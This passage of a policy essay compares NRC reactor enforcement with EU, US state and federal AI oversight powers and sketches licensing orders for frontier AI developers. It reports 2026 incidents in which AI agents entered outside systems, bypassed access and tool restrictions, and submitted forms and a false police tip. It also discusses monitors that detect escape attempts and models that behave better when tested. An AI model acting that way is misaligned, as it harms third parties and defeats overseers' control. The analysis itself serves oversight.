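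Salem in New Jersey provides better evidence that conditions work, at least for repairs. The NRC kept Salem's two reactors shut in the mid-1990s until it was satisfied that the company had corrected 43 technical problems. According to a GAO review that Lochbaum cites, the NRC had known about 38 of them before the shutdown, two of them for nearly seven years. Regression to the mean can't explain the repairs, because faulty equipment stays faulty until someone repairs it. The company fixed the problems when the restart depended on it, after ordinary oversight had left them in place.

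But the improvement at Salem may not have lasted. Lochbaum writes that by 2003, several independent assessments showed safety levels at least as bad as before the 1990s shutdown. The NRC didn't require another long shutdown, so Salem doesn't count as a relapse in the figures above.

Economics also affects when reactors restart or close. In August 1982 the NRC ordered Southern California Edison to strengthen San Onofre Unit 1 against earthquakes before restarting it. Two years later, state regulators ruled that the company could no longer charge customers for the reactor unless it was running by the end of the year. The NRC then allowed a restart even though the company had not met the order, according to Lochbaum. A restart therefore doesn't prove that a plant has become safe. An owner may also decide that repairs cost too much, so a permanent closure doesn't prove that a plant was beyond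 repair.

Long shutdowns became less common. Nineteen began in the decade to 1995 and nine in the decade to 2005, with only one of those nine after 1997. *Discussion about the UCS report about "unlearned lessons"*, a post on the pro-nuclear blog Atomic Insights, reasonably objected to the Union of Concerned Scientists' claim that long shutdowns showed "no signs of stopping".

Such shutdowns became less common but did not stop. NRC pressure may have contributed to the decline, but the industry was also changing in other ways at the time. After the later shutdown at Fort Calhoun, *No More Fukushimas; No More Fort Calhouns* (2015) urged the NRC to formally study what had gone wrong there.

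### Two studies with better comparisons

One of those changes was ownership. States restructured their electricity markets, and regulated utilities sold about half of US power reactors to independent companies. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) compared the change in safety at reactors that were sold with the change at reactors that were not. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes trends that affect both groups. Hausman found that safety improved after the sales.

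Hausman counted unsafe events including fires and escalated enforcement, according to a summary published by LSE (2014). Sold plants generated much more electricity, which could have exposed them to more of these events. The middle date for the sales was 2001, so a plant that seemed to recover after the NRC imposed conditions in the late 1990s may actually have benefited from a new owner.

Researchers would find it harder to use this method on NRC orders. Changes in state electricity markets led to the sales, whereas orders usually result from a plant's bad safety record. Researchers also couldn't use escalated enforcement as a measure of safety, because the order itself would count as a failure.

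A newer study, Benson's *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (2022), found that reactors whose operating licenses took longer to review later reported fewer safety incidents. A 1 percent longer review was associated with about 0.4 percent fewer incidents per month, after adjusting for the reactor's age, its technical features, and economic and political conditions. Benson says the data can't establish cause. The result is consistent with regulatory scrutiny improving safety, but it provides little evidence about conditions imposed after a violation, because these reviews took place before the reactors started up.

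### What the NRC could measure instead

The NRC could learn more from its own cases by tracking three things:

| Measure | How to count it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat findings | Problems with the same cause within three years of a repair | Rises when inspectors look harder |
| Time to closure | Time from the letter or order to its closure, compared with the original deadline | Staff can close a case too early |
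| Relapse | Share of plants back under heavier oversight within five years after conditions end | Shifts when the NRC changes its categories |

These periods are only suggestions, but the NRC should set its periods in advance so that nobody can pick the most flattering ones later. Repeat findings are probably the most useful of the three because they show whether the licensee dealt with the cause of a problem.

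The NRC doesn't appear to publish any of these statistics regularly. It does post inspection findings and each plant's oversight category online, so outsiders could count repeat findings and relapses by hand. Time to closure is harder to calculate because the NRC tracked its letters poorly, as auditors found in 2012.

In its 2019 *Audit of NRC's Oversight of Supplemental Inspection Corrective Actions*, the NRC Office of the Inspector General reported that the agency kept no central record of the repairs licensees planned for the two lower levels of supplemental inspection. This made it hard to ensure that anyone checked whether the repairs had worked. According to the later *Status of Recommendations* memo, NRC staff agreed to make the information easier to retrieve and proposed software changes, but the audit's recommendation was still open at that point.

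The NRC assesses its oversight program every year, but much of the assessment concerns the agency's own work. Aird (2026), in *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activites in Calendar Year 2025*, reports that 12 of 17 measures were green. The five that fell short covered inspection completion, inspectors' experience and qualifications, staffing, and the promptness of reports. Aird attributes four of the five to the government shutdown. These measures are useful, but an agency could score well on all of them while the plants it oversaw kept repeating the same mistakes. The NRC also suspended some of its self-assessment for 2024 and 2025, including the annual report to the commissioners.

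Relapses will soon be harder to track because the commissioners have approved two changes, which Safford recorded in a January 2026 memo. White findings that licensees identify themselves will no longer count toward a plant's oversight category, although inspectors will still follow them up. Several white results together will also no longer move a plant from the second category to the third. A plant with the same problems could therefore land in a better category than before. The NRC could keep the figures comparable by also calculating each plant's category under the old rules for a few years.

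## Finding equivalent powers in current AI law and commitments

Neither the European Union nor the United States licenses frontier AI developers, so regulators there cannot respond to a failure by changing a license. Some officials can still impose new duties by other means. As of early December 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, had the broadest powers of this kind but had only asked questions. US federal law had nothing comparable, and the two main state laws mostly hold developers to safety plans they write themselves.

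### The EU's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks. The companies that develop these models and put them on the EU market, called "providers", must document how the models work. For the most advanced models, which may pose "systemic risk", they must also address risks of large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists loss of control, cyberattacks and biological incidents among these risks.

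The AI Office, part of the European Commission, has enforced these duties since August 2, 2026. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three escalating powers. The office can demand documents and information (Article 91) and evaluate a model, with outside experts if necessary (Article 92). The Commission can also tell the provider to act (Article 93).

When the European Commission evaluates a model, the procedural rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) let it ask for the model's source code, its weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and any access that the provider's own staff have. The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging so that the provider can't see what the evaluators are testing. Before it appoints an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with AI providers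 over at least the previous 12 months.

### What Article 93 allows

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026, but the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 93* page marks no change to this article. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may request that a provider:

- comply with Articles 53 and 54, which mainly cover documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative
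- reduce a risk, if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model

Despite its name, an Article 93 request is much closer to an NRC order than to a confirmatory action letter, because the European Commission can fine a provider that intentionally or negligently fails to comply with a requested measure. Under *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

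However, the first item on the list omits Article 55, which contains the extra duties for systemic-risk models. The Commission therefore seems to need an evaluation before it can demand new safeguards against a systemic risk. The NRC can skip that step because it can base an order on a potentially hazardous condition.

The third item doesn't mention an evaluation, so as written, the Commission can seek a recall more easily than a safeguard. But EU law requires measures to be proportionate, and a court would probably ask why the Commission had not tried a milder measure.

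*Recital 169* of the Act's preamble, as published by Mishcon de Reya, confirms that providers can challenge the Commission's decisions in the EU's Court of Justice. Under the EU treaties, a decision stays in force during a challenge unless the provider persuades the court to suspend it, whereas an ordinary NRC order normally doesn't take effect until the hearing is over.

The July rules also let the Commission order interim measures, which can include keeping a model off the market, before it opens a case that could lead to a fine. There must be an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and the Commission must find prima facie (on a first look at the evidence) that the provider broke the law.

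This is the nearest EU counterpart to an immediately effective NRC order. The NRC's power is broader in one way, because the agency can act on a danger even when nobody has broken a rule. The EU power may also be open to challenge, because Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures and the Commission adopted the July rules under provisions on evaluations and fines. A provider could argue that this was not a sufficient legal basis for blocking a model.

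### Making a provider's promises binding

The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before it requests a measure. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, Article 93(3) lets the Commission make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which companies can end an investigation by changing their behavior, without a formal finding that they broke the law.

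It also resembles an NRC confirmatory order, but the consequences of breaking the terms are less certain. Under the July rules, the Commission can reopen a closed case if a provider breaks its commitments. But Article 101 provides for fines when a provider ignores a "measure requested" under Article 93 and doesn't separately mention commitments. A provider could argue that the Commission must prove the original infringement before imposing a fine.

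Outsiders also have little say. In competition cases, the Commission must publish a summary of the proposed commitments and invite comments before it accepts them. Article 93 does not require this, so the public might first see the terms once they are final, as happens after NRC mediation.

The July 2026 amendment, part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, created a clearer procedure for a different group of products. The text on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, gives the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, such as a developer's own chatbot. Under the new Articles 75a to 75c, the office can:

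- investigate a suspected breach and inspect the company's premises in the EU
- make the company's commitments binding, or reject them with reasons if they would not ensure compliance
- order the company to take necessary measures within a reasonable period
- fine a company for breaking a binding commitment
- add a penalty for each day of delay, up to 5 percent of average daily income or turnover

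These articles settle the question that Article 101 leaves open, but only for breaches of the rules on AI systems. The duties to control systemic risk apply to models and stay under Article 93. Some of the rules on high-risk systems don't start until December 2027, so for now the AI Office has fewer rules to enforce with these powers.

### How far the Commission has gone

The Commission does not appear to have used Article 93 yet. The AI Office sent its first formal information requests on August 24, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On September 11, a spokesman warned that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

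The main test so far concerns OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents broke into other organizations' systems during the summer. Both companies voluntarily gave the AI Office documents. The office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the office asked how the companies had since changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices.

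On December 6, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open that month or in January. The Commission said it had so far "only sent requests for information", which in NRC terms are demands for information.

It might not get much further if the Act doesn't apply. The Act exempts research, and some lawyers argue that the exemption covers testing, which is when both incidents happened. Bloomberg's sources thought the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the Commission may have no power over some of the most serious failures, because a developer can lose control of a model before releasing it. Reactor operators have no similar exemption. They need an NRC license before they load fuel, so the rules already apply when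 they start testing.

Several groups want the European Commission to be bolder. In an open letter that Uuk summarizes, The Future Society and other organizations urged EU leaders to support the full range of enforcement, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. They pointed out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers say about themselves. Christoph favors early use of binding commitments but warns that providers would take vague assurances as a sign that the AI Office wanted to avoid confrontation.

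The AI Office may also lack the people to check compliance. Christoph describes the unit that oversees systemic-risk models as small, and cites a recommendation for at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030. A binding commitment to improve an AI developer's internal controls could need as much checking as the repairs at Millstone did.

### What California and New York can do

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report when they release a new frontier model. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident poses an imminent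 risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

The state's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation, including when a developer doesn't follow its own framework. This gives the framework more legal force than a promise in a confirmatory action letter.

But developers can rewrite their frameworks, though they must publish any material change, with their reasons, within 30 days. A confirmatory action letter leaves a reactor operator similar freedom. A developer could therefore legally weaken an inconvenient safeguard, as long as it did so openly and the new framework still covered the subjects the law requires.

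SB 53 doesn't let any official add a safeguard to a framework, restrict a model or suspend its use. The attorney general might get such terms in a settlement, but a $1 million penalty per violation is weak leverage against a company with billions in revenue.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on changes that brought it close to SB 53. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must publish their safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them and publish yearly reports. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

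The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would also have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The agreement with Hochul removed that ban, which was the part of the law that came closest to a power to stop a model. Supporters of the narrower approach can argue that state officials aren't equipped to judge whether a model is safe and that disclosure lets others do so. But when a disclosure reveals a serious problem, neither state has a clear power to require a solution.

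The closest equivalent to an agreed order in current US law is the consent order that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) uses to settle charges of unfair or deceptive business practices, which binds the company for years. Facebook's 2019 privacy settlement included a $5 billion penalty and 20 years of obligations, with regular outside assessments. The FTC could seek a similar order against an AI developer that misled customers about safety. It would struggle to get one if the developer had been honest about a model's dangers and no consumer had yet been harmed.

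### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

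The companies agreed on dates in early December. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls |
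| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors meet to check compliance |

The companies have to hire auditors by a fixed date, but the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could comply by signing a contract in December and still have no audit results by summer.

A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty under the accord, according to *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026). The White House could criticize the company or push for binding rules. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering giving the accord legal force.

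The accord and a confirmatory action letter both record voluntary promises, but the accord is weaker because it creates no legal duty to report a delay and the White House cannot issue an order to enforce the promises.

A company could unintentionally make its pledge to get an outside audit legally binding by including it in the framework it publishes under California's SB 53. If the company then skipped the audit, the state attorney general could sue.

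*White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president said at the launch that the administration prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. This approach has the advantage of speed, since the six companies accepted specific dates about nine weeks after signing, while Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law. It is much less useful after a serious failure, when the company has a reason to refuse and the government can't compel it.

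### Anthropic's draft bill

Bills that haven't passed will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The next Congress may be more receptive. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarizes, Democrats won both chambers in November, partly because of voters' concerns about AI and data centers.

Anthropic has been circulating a draft AI safety bill among lawmakers. Politico obtained the draft in October, and Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes its contents. Under the draft, independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess each lab. The labs could pay them, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. If evaluators found an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists, they would have to report it within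 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

Under Anthropic's draft AI bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. A judge in Washington, DC, would decide whether to halt the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

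This is a power to impose an order, but it reverses the NRC's sequence, because the government would have to win in court before it could stop anything, even in an emergency. The "imminent" test is also demanding, and NRC staff could not have met it at Davis-Besse in 2001.

The news reports describe a power to block a model rather than to let it run on stricter terms. A judge might be able to write a narrower order, such as one allowing a release once the developer adds a safeguard. But if the government has to prove an imminent catastrophe first, it can't use such conditions to deal with a problem early.

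Anthropic called the proposals "sensible policies". The best argument for the bill's court test is that it would stop officials from blocking a model for political reasons or on flimsy evidence. Safety advocates objected that the bill would make a dangerous model harder to stop, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. They considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress, partly because evaluators would not need a license. The draft would also override some state laws, in wording that Anthropic admitted was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite.

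### Stricter proposals

An older bill in the same Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, relies on testing before release. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced it in September 2025. It would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing program before deploying them, or pay at least $1 million a day.

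Supporters argue that Congress needs reliable evidence about these systems before it can design permanent rules. Critics of mandatory testing worry about delays and about handing valuable code to the government. The bill bars developers from releasing a system unless they take part in the tests, but it doesn't clearly let the department require a particular safeguard when a system does badly.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since gone further than his company's draft. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, he called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside labs and a government power to block risky training. He also proposed waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause.

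The waiting period would work like a technical specification at a reactor, because it would bind every developer, including those that had done nothing wrong. The power to block training is closer to an NRC suspension. An agency with that power could also agree not to use it in return for safeguards, as the NRC did with its draft order at Davis-Besse.

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to the Axios article *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He meant that the rules would serve the companies they were supposed to control. The worry is reasonable for resident evaluators and repeated assessments, which a large lab can afford more easily than a new competitor. It is less persuasive for a power to block training, which would mostly affect the largest labs.

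Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI*, a November article in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects that the bill would cover systems people already use.

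The case for a ban is that no license conditions can make a superintelligent system safe if nobody can control it. An agency can order a reactor operator to replace a pump because engineers know what a working pump looks like. But a ban gives officials no way to deal with a developer whose system is legal but whose safety controls are poor. Casar has since called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

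### How the powers compare with the NRC's

| Power or proposal | Closest NRC tool | If the company doesn't comply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Article 93 measures | Imposed order | Fine of up to 3 percent of turnover or €15 million | In force, apparently unused |
| EU Article 93(3) commitments | Agreed order | Commission can reopen the case; basis for a fine less clear | In force, apparently unused |
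| EU interim measures | Immediately effective imposed order | Depends on how the Commission enforces its decision | In force, apparently unused |
| EU Articles 75b and 75c, for AI systems | Agreed order and imposed order | Fines and daily penalties | In force |
| SB 53 frameworks | Letter, but enforceable | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
| RAISE Act safety plans | Letter, but enforceable | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Starts January 1, 2027 |
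| FTC consent order | Agreed order | Penalties for breaking the order | In force, limited to unfair or deceptive practices |
| White House accord | Letter, without the reporting duties | No penalty | Voluntary |
| Anthropic draft bill | Imposed order, through a court | Would depend on the court | Draft under revision |
| Hawley and Blumenthal bill | None; testing is a condition of release | At least $1 million a day | Not passed |
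| Amodei outline | Imposed order, for blocking training | Not yet law | Outline only |
| Sanders and Casar bill | None; a general ban | Not yet law | Not passed |

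## Writing these powers into a frontier AI license

If Congress required developers to hold a license for the most capable AI models and created an agency to enforce that requirement, the agency could use most of the NRC's tools. It would have to change nearly all of them, though, because AI models can be moved and the rules for them would be new. The NRC regulates reactors that stay in one place, under rules that engineers have refined for decades.

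### The OpenAI and Anthropic incidents of 2026

AI companies often run their models as agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves with tools such as a web browser. In 2026, some of these agents took unauthorized actions on outside systems.

On June 18, an OpenAI research model entered a restricted Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*.

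Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models got into other organizations' systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them online.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had similar trouble with Claude Mythos 5, which it had deliberately allowed to access the internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorized actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

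On October 9, Anthropic disclosed another group of cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had exploited a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around access restrictions and limits on its own tools. Some of the websites involved belonged to federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic said the cases had minimal real-world impact and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

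*Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) adds that a model sent the State Department 20 visa applications, none of which the department processed. Philadelphia police received a false tip about a homicide. Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

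### Four differences from a reactor

The NRC can presume that a plant following its rules is safe enough, but an AI agency could not make a similar presumption, because nobody has yet agreed on rules that would justify it.

Nuclear regulators once had a similar problem. Nuclear safety standards developed slowly, according to *Fission for Algorithms* (Guerra and Khlaaf, 2025), a report for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry. Congress opened nuclear power to private companies in 1954, but the first major study to estimate the chances of severe reactor accidents came out in 1975. The NRC moved away from that study in 1979 because of gaps in its data and methods. The Three Mile Island accident soon afterwards was of a type the study had rated among the most likely.

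Congress could license AI developers before a complete safety standard exists. But the license should treat compliance with the agency's rules as a minimum and let the agency act on dangers the rules don't cover. Developers would know less about what the agency might demand, which is a good reason to put time limits on its emergency powers and require it to explain each use in writing.

The agency would also have far more to inspect than its staff could read. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts (records of what a model did) after its first search missed an incident. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, and Claude reviewed those. A person who spent five minutes on each flagged transcript would need about 380 years of full-time work, roughly twice what the outside engineers spent at Millstone. The agency would have to use AI reviewers too, and test them, especially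 when a company's own model checks that company's logs.

AI models also differ from reactors in that anyone who has a model's weights can copy them. If a developer publishes the weights or a thief takes them, the agency can still give orders to the developer but can't recall the copies. For models with open weights, most conditions would therefore have to apply before release.

Finally, AI incidents can unfold within days or hours, but under the NRC's basic procedure, a licensee normally has 20 days just to answer an order.

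### A letter with binding reporting duties

Confirmatory action letters carry over to AI licensing almost unchanged. They don't depend on a settled safety standard, because the company and the agency only have to agree on what the company will do next. The agency can also send one within days.

The binding part of the letter would matter even more for an AI company than for a reactor. An NRC inspector may notice that a licensee has restarted a pump, but nobody outside an AI company would see it reconnect a test to the internet. The letter should therefore require the company to give notice before it changes anything it has promised. Some notices would be due within hours.

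The letter should also expire, perhaps after 60 days. The NRC's letter to Davis-Besse stayed in place for almost two years. An expiry date would make staff decide whether they need an order.

A confirmatory action letter only works if the agency could issue an order instead. On October 9, the White House task force on AI told companies to report and correct incidents, and said that "this notification and remediation process is not optional". Curi and colleagues noted that the task force did not say what would happen to a company that refused. A confirmatory action letter sounds milder than the task force's statement, but a company that ignores its reporting duties has broken the law.

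### Consent in exchange for a waived hearing

A developer that accepts an order should be able to waive its own right to a hearing, as an NRC licensee can. Consent would be even more useful for AI than for reactors, because without a settled standard the agency would struggle to prove that a particular safeguard was necessary. The developer also usually knows better than the agency which safeguards would work.

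For AI, the rules should change so that a developer's consent to a settlement doesn't shut out everyone else. A reactor's neighbors are easy to identify, but an AI agent can affect any organization with a website. Anyone the agent has already affected should have a say in the settlement. The agency should publish the proposed terms for two weeks of comment, and any urgent safeguards should bind the company during that time.

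Another risk is that a large developer will agree to expensive terms that suit its own business, and the agency will then expect the same from competitors. The order should bind only the company that signed it. If the agency wants a general rule, it should propose one and justify the cost.

### Immediate effect on adequate evidence

An AI agency would need this power more than the NRC does, because a month's delay could make an order pointless. It could also get some evidence more easily. At Davis-Besse in 2001, nobody could confirm a leak without shutting the reactor down. An AI agency could check a company's logs to see what an agent did without shutting the agent down, provided that the license requires the company to keep the logs and gives the agency access.

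"Adequate evidence" is harder to apply when people disagree about what counts as dangerous. The license should name some events that justify an immediate order, such as:

- an agent entering an outside system without permission
- a company restoring access that it had promised to keep off
- missing or altered logs
- a false statement to the agency

The list should not be exhaustive, because new kinds of failure will appear.

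Mistaken orders could also do more harm in AI. When the NRC shuts a reactor, other power plants can usually make up the lost electricity. If an agency suspended a model that hospitals and businesses relied on, they might have no immediate substitute. Orders should therefore stop the dangerous activity and, where possible, leave the rest of the service running. They should also lapse after 30 days unless a judge extends them. David Geisen's ban lasted more than three and a half years before a licensing board lifted it, and an AI developer could lose its business in much less time.

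This power fails for weights that are already public. The agency could still make the developer stop hosting the model, warn users and hold back the next version.

### Independent assessment for a fixed term

Anthropic's experience supports this feature. The company first searched about 141,000 transcripts for incidents and found three. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, it found a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it without METR's help, but only because it was preparing for an outside review.

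The Millstone safeguards for outside verifiers would suit AI well. The agency approves the assessor, the assessor reports to the agency and the company at the same time, and someone other than the company chooses the sample. A 12-month ban on the assessor doing further work for the company would be harder to keep, because few firms can assess frontier models. The agency could shorten the ban if it would otherwise run out of assessors.

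The five-year term used at Davis-Besse is too long to plan for when developers replace their models within months. Two years is more realistic, with a new assessment whenever the company starts using a significantly more capable model. Assessors must also follow the same safety rules as the company, since the UK incidents happened during a test run by an outside body. They should work on the company's own secure systems to avoid creating another opportunity to steal the weights.

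### Restart checklists

A checklist would help the agency decide when a company may resume an activity, but it would have to account for later changes to the model. A repaired valve stays the same, but a developer can retrain a model or give it new tools, and a fix that worked before may stop working. Each item on the list should name the model version and tools that the assessor tested, and the company should have to repeat the test after a major change.

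The agency should also prefer results to paperwork. An AI company could hire a monitoring team and then ignore it, as two nuclear plants ignored the safety engineers they housed in the parking lot. A better item would be how many staged incidents the team caught, and how quickly.

### Publication

An AI regulator could publish its letters and orders, as the NRC does, except for incident details that might expose a weakness in someone else's system. Anthropic did not name the organizations in its October report, partly for this reason and partly because they had asked not to be named.

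The agency should publish the terms and deadlines immediately, but could withhold technical details until the affected organization has fixed the weakness. It should limit this delay, perhaps to 90 days unless the organization shows that it needs longer. Otherwise, a company could cite other people's security as a reason to keep embarrassing details secret.

### Relaxing conditions for good cause

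The agency would need to relax conditions often, because AI methods change quickly. A condition serves no purpose once the model it covers is retired, and a better safeguard may replace the one a condition requires. The NRC's considerations for good cause cover both cases.

But AI companies would have a stronger motive to ask for relief, since a month's delay could put them behind a competitor. The license should state that a rival's release is not by itself good cause for relief. Without that rule, each company could use the others' progress to get out of its own conditions. The agency should also publish the total extra time it has granted on each condition, so that a series of short extensions doesn't go unnoticed.

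### A worked example: the letter

This example starts from Anthropic's October 9 disclosure. Everything after that date is invented, including the agency. In reality, Anthropic suspended live access voluntarily.

The agency calls the company the same day. On October 13, it sends a letter confirming five promises:

1. Live internet access stays off in all internal evaluations until the agency agrees in writing that it can return.
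2. From October 16, a person approves any form that an agent in internal use is about to submit to a government website.
3. By October 20, the company notifies every affected organization and offers to help repair any harm.
4. By November 12, it finishes searching its transcripts back to January 1 and reports the causes.
5. It keeps all the relevant transcripts.

The second promise is there because the October report covered internal use as well as evaluations, while the suspension covered only evaluations.

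The company's reporting duties are binding. It must tell the agency about any new incident within 24 hours, give 72 hours' notice before restoring access or changing a promise, say as soon as it expects to miss a date, and confirm in writing when it has finished. If it restores access after giving notice, it breaks a promise but not the law, and the notice period gives the agency three days to issue an order first. Restoring access secretly is a violation.

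The letter expires on December 12. By then, the agency wants legally binding control over the return of internet access, which a letter can't provide.

### A worked example: the agreed order

Mediation begins on November 2 and can last up to 30 days. The agency offers to waive a fine and a formal citation in return for broader changes than the company would otherwise have to make. The two sides sign an agreement on November 20, and the suspension of live access becomes binding that day. The public can comment until December 4, and the final order takes effect on December 11.

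| Subject | What the company must do | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Live access | Keep it off until the company passes the completion test | From November 20 |
| Blocking | Stop unauthorized actions before they happen, end the task and alert a person | Before live access returns |
| Log searches | Search the transcripts of all agents with internet access every week | From December 11 |
| Notice | Tell the agency and the affected organization about an incident within 24 hours, with a full account within 15 days | From December 11 |
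| Contractors | Apply the same rules to outside firms that build or run its tests | January 15, 2027 |
| Assessor | Hire an assessor that the agency has approved | January 15, 2027 |
| Assessments | Have the assessor report to the agency and the company at the same time | Every three months |
| End date | Comply until the order ends, or for up to one more year if there is a repeat incident | December 11, 2028 |

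The blocking term builds on an existing Anthropic system, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. When the system detects a model aggressively probing or trying to escape a test environment, or unexpectedly getting internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. The order would have to extend the system to agents that are supposed to be online, because an agent with permission to browse can still misuse a form.

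### A completion test

Anthropic will keep live access off until it is confident that it can monitor and control its agents, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, 2026, *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту*). That is a reasonable voluntary position for a company, but an inspector can't check whether a company is confident. The Millstone order had the same flaw because it required oversight until the NRC was satisfied.

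The order could instead require four results:

1. The assessor runs 3,000 tasks on copies of real websites, cut off from the internet. The tasks tempt the model to get around a restriction. No unauthorized action gets past the company's safeguards.
2. The assessor stages 300 unauthorized actions of its own. The blocking system stops all of them and alerts a person within five minutes.
3. The assessor picks 10,000 recent transcripts and finds no incident that the company missed.
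4. Live access returns for one-tenth of evaluations, and 30 days pass without a new incident.

The numbers in the first two items assume that a system fails with probability *p* on each run and that the runs are independent. The chance of no failures in *n* runs is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 5 percent when *p* is 3/*n*. After 3,000 clean runs, the assessor can therefore be about 95 percent confident that the failure rate on such tasks is below 1 in 1,000. After 300 clean staged actions, the limit is 1 in 100. With 43 runs, the size of the UK institute's test, a clean result would only show that the rate is below about 7 percent.

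Even a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 may be too high, because a company that ran a million similar tasks could have up to 1,000 failures. The model may also behave better if it recognizes that it is being tested, and real websites will contain problems that the assessor didn't think of. For these reasons, access returns in stages and the weekly searches continue after the company passes.

### A worked example: the imposed order

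Suppose the mediation never gets that far. On November 10, an employee comes to the agency with network records indicating that some evaluations are back online. The company gave no notice, and it refuses to disconnect them. Nothing like this happened at Anthropic, but a license has to cover the possibility.

The agency issues an order with immediate effect. Its main term could read:

> By 6 p.m. Eastern time on November 11, 2026, the licensee shall disconnect every internal evaluation of an AI agent from the public internet. By noon on November 12, its chief security officer shall confirm this under oath and send the agency the network records that show it.

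The company's October report and the network records would probably be adequate evidence. Unlike under Anthropic's draft bill, the agency would not have to show that a catastrophe was imminent. The company could keep selling its models and running tests offline.

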